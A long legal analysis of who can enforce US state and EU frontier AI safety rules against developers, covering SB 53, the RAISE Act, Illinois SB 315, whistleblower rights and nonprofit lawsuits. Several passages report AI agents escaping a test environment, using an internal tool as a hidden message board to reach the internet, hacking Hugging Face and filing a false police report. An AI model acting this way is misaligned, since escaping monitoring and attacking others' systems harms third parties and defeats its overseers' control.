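# Private and citizen-suit enforcement of frontier AI rules

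## Who can enforce a rule against an AI developer

Private enforcement of frontier AI rules is the attempt by people and organisations outside government to make developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models meet their legal duties. In the United States, enforcement is left almost entirely to state attorneys general, and a private person who spots a breach can do little except complain. Other American laws give private parties a larger role. Environmental groups can sue polluters, employees can keep part of the money recovered when they sue companies for cheating the government, and a 2021 Texas statute lets people with no connection to an abortion sue the doctor who performed it. Each of these approaches could in principle be used against an AI developer, but each faces legal obstacles.

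California passed the first American frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act or SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed with its RAISE Act, and Illinois became the third state in 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The core duties are much the same in all three states. A large developer must publish a safety framework, which explains how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer largely chooses what to promise in the framework, but is then legally required to follow it. It must also publish information about its models, assess their catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) sets out. Illinois also requires an independent outside audit.

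Suppose a developer promises in its framework to assess every new model for the risk of escaping human control and to publish the result, but releases a model without doing so. Who can do anything about it if nobody has been hurt yet?

The example resembles a real dispute. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In May 2026, OpenAI had published a framework under which it would rate each new model in four risk categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings for the models OpenAI released afterwards, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under a different internal framework, which had no loss-of-control category. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes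 watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported an earlier dispute, in which the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards its framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that its wording was ambiguous. A court could decide what the wording means, but only if someone with the right to sue brings a case.

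### Six ways to enforce a rule

Public enforcement is enforcement by a government body. An attorney general can investigate the developer that skipped its assessment, subpoena documents and ask a court for a penalty. In New York, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* lists a developer's failure to follow its own framework among the violations. The attorney general does not have to show that anyone was harmed, and can also decide not to act.

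California's suit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026, illustrates how much a public enforcer can seek. In July, OpenAI's AI agents got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials had considered the attack below SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Bonta sued for public nuisance and under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in general. He wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of any wrongful profits and $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

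A damages suit compensates a person who has suffered a loss. In the running example, a user could bring one only if the unassessed model harmed that user, and would normally have to link the harm to the developer's failure. California recently created such a right in a law on chatbots for children. Mondaq's *California Opens the Courthouse Door* (2026) explains that under "Adam's Law", which the governor signed in September 2026, a child can sue a chatbot operator only after actual harm, not for a technical violation alone. A claim for financial loss requires a loss above $1,000, and a claim for emotional distress requires serious distress. Setting a minimum award makes small losses worth suing over. A pending New Jersey bill would let harmed users claim their actual losses or $5,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI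 Chatbots as Products*.

Damages suits are still a poor fit for frontier AI rules. A safety framework is meant to prevent a disaster, and a suit that has to wait for the disaster comes too late. Before then, the public has an enforcement interest: it wants the rule obeyed, which is different from having a claim to compensation.

A citizen suit is one that a statute lets private persons bring to stop or penalise a violation. Many American environmental laws allow such suits. Under the Clean Water Act, people who use a polluted river can sue the polluter, usually after giving the government 60 days' notice so that it can act first. If they win, the court can order the pollution to stop and impose a penalty, which goes to the Treasury, and the plaintiffs can recover their legal costs. With a similar clause in a frontier AI law, a nonprofit could ask a court to order a developer to carry out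 a required assessment it had skipped.

In a qui tam suit, a private person, called the relator, sues in the government's name for a share of any money recovered. The main federal example, the False Claims Act, covers fraud against the government. It would therefore apply to the running example only in a special case, such as if the developer sold its model to a federal agency and obtained payment by falsely certifying that it had followed its framework. An engineer who knew about the missing assessment would be well placed to sue as the relator.

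A bounty statute lets a person sue a violator and collect a fixed sum, even if the violation neither injured that person nor defrauded the government. Anyone who noticed a gap between the developer's framework and its release documents could sue and keep the money.

Paying rewards for information is the mildest form of private enforcement, because the informant never goes to court. The US Securities and Exchange Commission does this for financial misconduct, paying informants a percentage of the penalties it collects. In AI, a reward can lead an engineer to report a missing assessment that an agency would not otherwise have discovered, but the agency alone decides whether to act.

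| Way to enforce | Who sues | Must the suer be injured? | Who controls the case | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public enforcement | A government body, such as an attorney general | No | The government body | Usually the state; sometimes victims |
| Damages suit | The injured person | Yes | The injured person | The injured person |
| Citizen suit | A person or group that the statute allows to sue | Yes in federal court; in state court it depends on state law | The plaintiff, though the government can often act first | Usually the state; the plaintiff may recover legal costs |
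| Qui tam suit | The relator, in the government's name | No; the injury is the government's | The relator, unless the government takes over or ends the case | The government and the relator share it |
| Bounty suit | Anyone the statute allows to sue | Not under the statute; yes in federal court | The plaintiff | The plaintiff |
| Reward for information | The agency, if it chooses to act | No | The agency | The state, which pays the informant |

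Legislators can combine private and public enforcement. Adam's Law lets harmed children sue and lets public prosecutors seek up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation, so a prosecutor can act even if no family sues.

### Four questions for a private enforcer

Anyone outside government who wants to take the developer to court has to get past four questions.

- Does the law give a right to sue? A private right of action is a right, given by a statute or read into it by a court, for a private person to sue over a violation. Without one, the case fails even if the developer plainly broke the rule.
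- Does the plaintiff have standing? Standing is the stake that a plaintiff must have in a dispute before a court will hear the case. Disapproval of the developer's conduct, however sincere, is ordinarily too little in a federal court.
- Is anyone immune? An immunity is a legal protection that blocks a suit, or an award of damages, even against someone who did wrong. Governments and their officials have several kinds, contractors sometimes share in them, and legislators can create new ones.
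- Has a contract closed the way? People often give up their right to go to court when they accept terms of service, for example by agreeing to send any dispute to a private arbitrator. Harder cases arise when a company uses such terms against a non-signatory, a person who never agreed to them, or against someone who sues on the state's behalf.

Most AI laws do not let private parties sue to enforce them. Stortz, Callen and Love, in *Litigation Minute*, surveyed the early state laws on generative AI in 2024 and found that most reserved enforcement for public agencies. Tennessee's law was an exception because it lets people sue over unauthorised copies of their voice or likeness. Colorado's 2024 AI Act classed violations as deceptive trade practices, which private persons in Colorado can ordinarily sue over, but expressly ruled out private suits for those violations. New York's frontier AI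 law likewise provides that it may not be read as creating a private right of action.

Immunity could become a larger obstacle. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, told a House committee that Congress was under pressure to grant AI developers broad immunity, which the group opposed. Such immunity could block a suit even by a plaintiff with a real injury and a clear right to sue.

### Federal and state courts

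Whether a plaintiff has standing to sue depends on whether a federal or state court hears the case. In federal court, Article III of the Constitution requires a plaintiff to show an injury in fact, meaning a concrete, particular harm that has happened or is about to happen. Congress can create a right to sue, but it cannot waive this requirement.

The limits of Article III do not bind state courts, even when they decide questions of federal law, as the Supreme Court accepted in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989). Each state sets its own rule on standing. Some follow the federal test closely, while others leave their legislators more room to decide who may sue. Suits that fail in federal court for lack of injury can therefore go ahead in a state court. Goldberg and Hansen (2025) treat this as a danger in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute,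 a Washington think tank.

The nonprofit that discovers the missing assessment might be able to sue in state court but not in federal court. Suppose a state passes a law that lets any resident sue a developer for breaking its own framework. A federal court would dismiss the nonprofit's suit if it could show no injury beyond the breach, but a state court could hear the same complaint if the state's standing rule allowed it. The developer could not easily avoid the suit by moving it to federal court. Defendants can move some state cases there, for instance when the parties come from different states and enough money is at stake, but a federal court that finds no injury in fact generally has to send the case back. Since the American frontier AI laws now in force are state laws, state courts are the more promising place for a private enforcer with no injury.

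### The dispute over private enforcement

Supporters of private enforcement argue that public authorities lack the staff, the information or the will to enforce the rules alone. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, take no side on private suits but describe problems that support much of this argument: rules may go unenforced if the responsible agency lacks expertise or money, and breaches inside a company are hard to see without whistleblowers, audits or investigations. In November 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, California's attorney general was still planning to hire an AI expert, according to Jenner & Block's *Client Alert* (2025). A year later, his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. That supports the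 claim that public authorities lack information, but a nonprofit would start with even less because it has no subpoena power before it sues. Opponents fear that lawyers will sue for profit when no one has been harmed. Goldberg and Hansen point to the federal law on unwanted calls and texts, which allows up to $1,500 per message and produced 2,788 cases in 2024, and to one woman who filed more than 600 suits over hotel websites with no intention of staying at the hotels. They add that a public prosecutor can let a company correct an honest mistake, while a lawyer who lives off penalties has little reason to. Their paper deals mainly with AI in decisions about jobs, insurance and health care, where a single error can affect thousands of people and multiply the penalties, whereas a frontier AI rule binds only a handful of companies. Their objection is also strongest against bounty suits, in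 which the plaintiff keeps the money. A citizen suit that sends the penalty to the state removes much of the profit motive, but it then depends on nonprofits that can afford to sue some of the richest companies in the world.

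## Frontier AI laws that reserve enforcement to public authorities

California, New York and Illinois each allow the state attorney general to seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own safety framework. None gives a nonprofit or an ordinary resident the same power. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the other two will take effect on 1 January 2027.

### The enforcement clauses

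The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) subjects a large developer to a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report a serious incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. It can be recovered only in "a civil action brought only by the Attorney General".

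That wording determines who can collect the penalty, but it lacks the express ban on private suits found in the New York and Illinois laws. This leaves open whether a private plaintiff could seek another remedy, such as an order to carry out a missing assessment. Such a plaintiff would probably lose. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the California Supreme Court refused to read a private right of action into a statute without clear evidence that the legislature intended one, and naming a single enforcer provides little such evidence. A more promising route is the Unfair Competition Law, which four nonprofits are using in a suit they filed in November 2026.

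New York's penalties were once much larger. An early version of the bill in the New York State Assembly capped them at 5% of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and at 15% for repeat violations. Since that bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million, the cap for a first violation would have been at least $5 million. The governor signed a later version in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026, according to the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment cut both maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation had carried up to $10 million and now carries up to $1 million, while the limit for repeat violations fell to $3 million from $30 million. The final text is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general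 business law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, sets the same maximum penalties as New York's law and also penalizes a fifth failure, not having the required independent audit. Only the attorney general can sue, and the money goes into a fund tied to that office. Developers do not have to publish and follow a framework until 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

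| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek it | "only" the attorney general | The attorney general | "exclusively" the attorney general |
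| Express ban on a private right of action | Not in the penalty clause | Yes | Yes |
| Where employees get a right to sue over retaliation | SB 53 itself | General employment law | The state's Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amends |

The bans in New York and Illinois rule out only suits whose sole basis is that the developer broke the frontier AI law. Legal Examiner, a legal news site, correctly warned readers that Illinois's SB 315 gives them no right to sue over harm caused by AI, but that law and New York's both leave existing rights and remedies alone. Someone injured by a model can still sue for negligence, for example.

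All three penalty clauses apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish basic information about it and report serious incidents, but the clauses set no penalty if it doesn't. For a large developer, even a $3 million penalty is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue. The total penalty therefore depends heavily on what counts as one violation, which none of the clauses defines. For example, a developer that released three models without the promised assessment might have committed one violation or three.

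New York and Illinois also give a second public body a small part in enforcement. Large developers must file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts. In New York they file it with an office in the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. These bodies can themselves impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or contains false information.

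Both states must set up a way for anyone to report a critical safety incident. The authorities must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. The channel is also of little use in the running example, because a skipped assessment is a breach of the framework and not an incident. Illinois will give outsiders better evidence from 2028, when an auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and the developer must publish the audit report with redactions. A nonprofit that reads about a breach in such a report will still have to ask the attorney general to act.

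### Employees who suffer retaliation

SB 53 does let one group of private people sue. It forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a danger or a violation, and employees who are punished anyway can take the developer to court. The California Legislature's bill protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers cannot use contracts to prevent such reports.

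Suppose an engineer is responsible for the loss-of-control assessment in the running example. Her manager tells her to skip it, she reports this to the attorney general, and the company dismisses her. In court, she first has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. The developer then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. While the case is pending, she can ask for a temporary order reinstating her. If she wins, the court can make the developer pay her legal fees.

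The engineer is suing over her dismissal, so the court cannot order the developer to carry out the assessment or pay the $1 million penalty. Her case could still help with enforcement, because she would present evidence about the missing assessment to show that she had reasonable cause, and she could demand internal documents that no outside group can obtain.

The right belongs only to employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learned of the missing assessment would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects employees who report suspected violations of law to the government. An independent contractor who tests models for the developer may have no protection under either law.

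Illinois reaches a similar result indirectly. SB 315 protects the same group of safety employees but creates no private right of action. It also amends the state's Whistleblower Act, which already lets employees sue over retaliation, to protect any employee who reports a violation of SB 315 in good faith. New York dropped its employee provisions from the final law. The early Assembly bill would have let employees ask a court for an injunction, awarded them up to $10,000 each for retaliation, and covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Employees must instead rely on the state's general whistleblower statute.

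### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders have no comparable right. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, a claim that depended on a few words in a table. The group could only publish its reasoning and hope that the attorney general agreed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists, for each risk it tracks, the level of capability that counts as "High", the harm that could follow and the safeguards OpenAI requires. The safeguards for High cybersecurity capability include protection "against misalignment" before large-scale use inside the company. Misalignment here means that a model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by hiding its abilities or sabotaging research. The safeguards include no further condition, but the description of harm refers to a model that might get around OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with"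 long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as its first model with High cybersecurity capability. In the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording on safeguards was ambiguous. It read the safeguards as depending on long-range autonomy, and wrote that it had no evidence that the model had this capability.

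The literal wording favours the Midas Project. OpenAI attached the safeguard to High cybersecurity capability and mentioned autonomy only when explaining a possible harm. Elsewhere in the framework, it required a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with any High capability. If the cybersecurity safeguard also depended on autonomy, it would add little to that requirement. OpenAI can answer that the only misalignment harm described in the cybersecurity row depends on autonomy, so without autonomy the safeguard would have nothing to guard against. The ambiguity was apparent before the dispute. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, an outside reader concluded that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards.

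If the safeguards were required, OpenAI would have had difficulty showing that it met them. It monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report at issue. Its claim about autonomy was also uncertain, because it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks carried out in a computer terminal. According to the same safety report, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had seen the model keep making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of work. A court would want to examine this kind of evidence, although it does not prove that the model could carry out an attack without human direction.

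Nolan reported that the Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world in completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should in any case have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

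After that reply, the Midas Project could not tell whether anyone was investigating its complaint. The group had no power to demand OpenAI's test results, and a court will not normally order an attorney general to bring a case. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* later presented the episode as part of a pattern in which safety commitments tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. This is the complainant's own view, and no court has tested it.

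A private right of action could have led to a ruling on the wording, which would also have shown other developers how courts will read their frameworks. The plaintiff might still have lost. The law excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, which would help OpenAI defend what it said about the model. The penalty clause has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, though a court might still accept a developer's reasonable reading of its own framework.

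### The investigation after the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its disputed misalignment safeguards for internal use. The attack involved models that OpenAI was testing internally, where those safeguards are supposed to work, but it does not settle the February dispute, which concerned an earlier model.

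The attack also exposed a gap in the law. SB 53, like its counterparts in New York and Illinois, treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that can count even without injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The theft of a company's data would usually fall outside all these categories. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

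Letting private parties sue would not have closed that gap, because there was no reporting violation to sue over. They could still have sued over any failure by OpenAI to follow its framework, since that duty applies whether or not an incident is serious enough to report.

Public authorities could use other laws. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over OpenAI's oversight and safeguards. By early September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation into the company. He said he was also watching whether the wider industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary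 of reporting by Politico. Bonta also had leverage from a binding agreement that OpenAI signed in 2025, when he cleared its corporate restructuring. The agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review the safety of each model.

At the end of September, Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described it as part of a continuing inquiry into incidents involving the company's models. In November, about four months after the attack, he sued under public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. A nonprofit can use the Unfair Competition Law but little else that Bonta used, because it lacks his subpoena power and has no agreement with OpenAI to enforce.

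In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by covering models still in training or testing and requiring developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information. The Next Web reported that the request came in the last days of the legislative session and that Politico considered it unclear whether the changes could pass in time. The changes would have widened developers' duties without changing who can enforce them. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. That bill passed the state's House unanimously with its ban on private suits.

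### Whether the states were right to exclude private suits

Goldberg and Hansen's paper for the Progressive Policy Institute defends a division of labour in which public lawyers seek fines and corrections, and private lawyers seek compensation for people who have been hurt. They argue that private lawyers don't need a new right to sue, because anyone harmed by AI can already sue under laws on deceptive trade, discrimination and privacy. In their view, a new right would mainly help lawyers whose clients have lost nothing.

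This is a reasonable answer for someone wrongly refused a job by an AI system. It does not help in the running example, where private people may have no claim under existing laws on discrimination and deception.

Goldberg and Hansen also worry that the threat of enormous damages forces companies to settle even when they have a good defence. One of their examples is *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, a case about unwanted calls that led to a $925 million verdict. The amount was so high because a class action adds together the damages for every call. An appeals court later set the award aside so that the trial court could consider whether it was unconstitutionally large. A frontier AI law could avoid such large awards by letting private plaintiffs seek only a court order, not damages.

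Goldberg and Hansen's account of securities law is more useful for drafting such a right. In the 1990s, Congress responded to abusive shareholder suits with a law that required plaintiffs to identify the false statement and show an actual loss. Goldberg and Hansen think this largely worked, and supporters of private suits can take it as evidence that careful drafting can prevent abuse without abolishing the suits. A nonprofit complaining about a missing assessment could not meet the loss requirement, but the first requirement is easy to adapt. A law could require the plaintiff to name the exact promise in the framework and the facts that suggest a breach, roughly as the Midas Project did in February.

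The general argument for private suits, that they make up for what public authorities lack in money, information or will, predates the debate on AI. *Private Enforcement* (2013), a study of American regulation by Burbank, Farhang and Kritzer, sets out this argument and also describes the drawbacks: judges without expertise end up making policy, plaintiffs take over choices that belong to prosecutors, and companies may become less willing to cooperate with regulators.

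The argument from information is strongest for employees, who can see whether an assessment took place. The Midas Project had access only to published documents, so it could find a disagreement over wording but could not establish whether the model had long-range autonomy. For nonprofits, a right to sue would have to include access to internal documents during the case, and developers would object that this put trade secrets and security measures at risk.

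The evidence on whether officials are unwilling to enforce the law is mixed. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI even though he had earlier negotiated with it. His office's silence about GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to interpret, because the public can't tell whether it ignored the complaint or investigated and decided that OpenAI's reading was defensible. That uncertainty is an argument for letting someone else ask a court to decide.

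Developers also write many of the promises that courts would enforce under frontier AI laws, a weakness that most regulation lacks. Public penalties already give developers a reason to keep those promises vague, and letting more people sue over precise ones would strengthen it. New York partly addresses this by requiring a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles each listed risk, whereas Illinois requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. If legislators add private suits, they would do well to set minimum contents for the framework at the same time.

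### Private routes in the European Union

The European Union concentrates public enforcement in a single body but gives private parties more ways to act. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Article 88 gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce these duties, so national regulators cannot fine a developer for a missing assessment. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

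Under Article 89, only "downstream providers", companies that build someone else's general-purpose model into their own AI systems, can complain to the Commission. They must describe the facts and name the provisions they think the developer has broken. A company that sells a medical chatbot built on an OpenAI model could complain, but the Midas Project could not. Under Article 85, anyone can complain to a national market surveillance authority, but that authority cannot enforce these duties itself and can at most ask the Commission to step in. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and a nonprofit could try to interest the panel in its findings. In each case the Commission decides whether to act.

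Consumer organisations may be able to go to court instead. Article 110 added the AI Act to the laws covered by the Representative Actions Directive, which lets organisations approved by a member state sue on behalf of consumers. These organisations can ask a national court to stop an infringement that harms or may harm consumers as a group, without proving that any individual consumer lost money or that the company was at fault. This is the nearest European equivalent of a citizen suit. In the running example, an approved organisation could in principle ask a court to order the missing assessment.

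The suit could fail if a court decides that duties to prevent large-scale disasters protect the public in general, and that a breach does not affect people as consumers. It could also fail if the court reads the Commission's "exclusive" power as excluding national courts. Article 88 is probably better read as only dividing work between the Commission and national regulators, because Article 110 covers the whole AI Act without excluding the rules on general-purpose models.

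Experience with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, supports that reading. The Commission is also that act's only public enforcer, yet in 2025 a regional court in Mainz ruled against Google under it in a suit by the company behind the German email services GMX and Web.de. The comparison is imperfect because the Digital Markets Act sets out how national courts and the Commission should coordinate, and the AI Act does not. Many of the Digital Markets Act's duties also directly protect businesses that deal with a platform, while the AI Act's duty to assess a model's risks does not protect anyone in particular.

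Competitors can also sue under national law. In Germany, a company can sue a rival that gains an unfair advantage by breaking a rule meant to regulate market conduct. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), one pharmacist sued another for allegedly breaching data protection law by selling medicines through Amazon. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU data protection law did not prevent member states from allowing competitors to bring such suits, even though that law has its own regulators and its own remedies for the people affected.

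A European developer that pays for careful safety testing could use the same argument against a rival that skips it. It would have to persuade a German court that the duty to assess a model's risks regulates conduct in the market, and not only safety inside the company. A developer would be better equipped to sue than most nonprofits because its engineers can judge whether an assessment was adequate. But suing would invite the same scrutiny of its own models, which gives every developer a reason not to sue the others.

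## The November 2026 suit by four nonprofits to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop five AI companies from developing more capable models. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets a private plaintiff who has lost even a little money seek a court order against a business that breaks some other law. A nonprofit could also use the UCL to make a developer follow its own safety framework. That case would be easier to win than this one because it would ask the court for much less.

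### The complaint

The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post on the complaint, lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

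- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning systems that would match or far exceed people at most tasks
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs want a court order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the complaint, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The order would also stop them from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable systems. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* describes the plaintiffs'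 aim as a freeze until guardrails exist, but the proposed ceiling is fixed. A judge would have to decide whether a model that is better at programming but no better at biology counts as "more capable", and whether the ceiling includes models that a company had trained but not released.

The complaint argues that competition pushes each of the five companies towards more capable AI, which is a reason to sue them together. An order binding all five would remove each company's fear of falling behind the other four and let them slow down without making a deal among themselves. That matters because another lawsuit, which Bot Mutiny also mentions, accuses several of the same companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Developers outside the case could carry on as before.

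Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own leaders, and its quality varies. The complaint quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, predicting in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. A Hawaii resident who sued OpenAI in 2025 quoted the same remark in Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, but thought Altman was probably joking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%, but he was talking about AI as a whole, not any company's next model. Anthropic's November filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission is more useful. According to Athrappully (2026), the complaint cites the filing's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies can face penalties for misleading investors in such filings, so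 a court is likely to take the warning more seriously than an interview.

The complaint also describes actual incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face in July, unauthorised access to databases and an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents show that developers have lost control of their existing systems, but do not by themselves show that a more capable model would do worse.

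No defendant had responded in court by 13 November, and no later filing or ruling has come to light.

### How the law borrows from other laws

Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, part of the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A plaintiff needs to prove only one of these. A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other federal, state or local law. The California Supreme Court explained in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999) that the UCL makes such a breach a separate wrong.

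A simpler example is an earlier suit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed against OpenAI in September 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Its claim relied on California's computer crime statute, which lets the owner of a computer or its data sue a hacker. LASST didn't own the affected computers or data, and it said that as far as it knew no AI had hacked it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Its founder decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not. Under the UCL, LASST can ask a court to forbid further break-ins even though the victim has chosen not to sue.

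LASST must still meet the terms of the computer crime statute it borrows, which applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission. OpenAI can argue that it did not know what its agents were doing. A California law in force since January 2026 stops a developer from pleading that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but that law does not prove that the developer knew. LASST's best evidence of knowledge is a sequence of dates in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The agents had turned an internal software tool into a hidden message board and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

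A plaintiff can borrow even a law that gives private people no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a company sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to children, a crime that otherwise only prosecutors could pursue. The California Supreme Court let the case proceed because the right to sue came from the UCL, not the criminal statute. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the court let bank customers borrow a federal law on savings accounts after Congress had repealed the private right to sue under it.

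These rulings would help the nonprofit in the running example. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so the nonprofit could argue that skipping the assessment was unlawful and ask the court to order the developer to carry it out. The four plaintiffs have a harder task, because no statute forbids a company from developing superintelligence or using AI in its research. Of the five practices they challenge, only hacking clearly matches an existing prohibition. For the other four, they rely largely on public nuisance and on the word "unfair".

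A practice can be unfair even if no statute forbids it. California's appeals courts disagree about the test for unfairness when the plaintiff is not a competitor. Some weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, and others require a link to a public policy found in a specific law. Some have used a federal test, under which a practice is unfair if it causes consumers a substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided and that benefits do not outweigh.

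The complaint seems drafted with the public-policy test in mind. Athrappully reports that it accuses the companies of violating California's policies on safe frontier AI, public nuisance and unauthorised access to computers. It also alleges a present harm, because the threat of AI hacking forces other companies and individuals to spend more on security, according to *Организации съдят пет AI гиганта с искане да спрат развитието на технологията*, a summary of Politico's reporting in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. LASST similarly calls it unfair for OpenAI to push the harms of its unsafe decisions onto others, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

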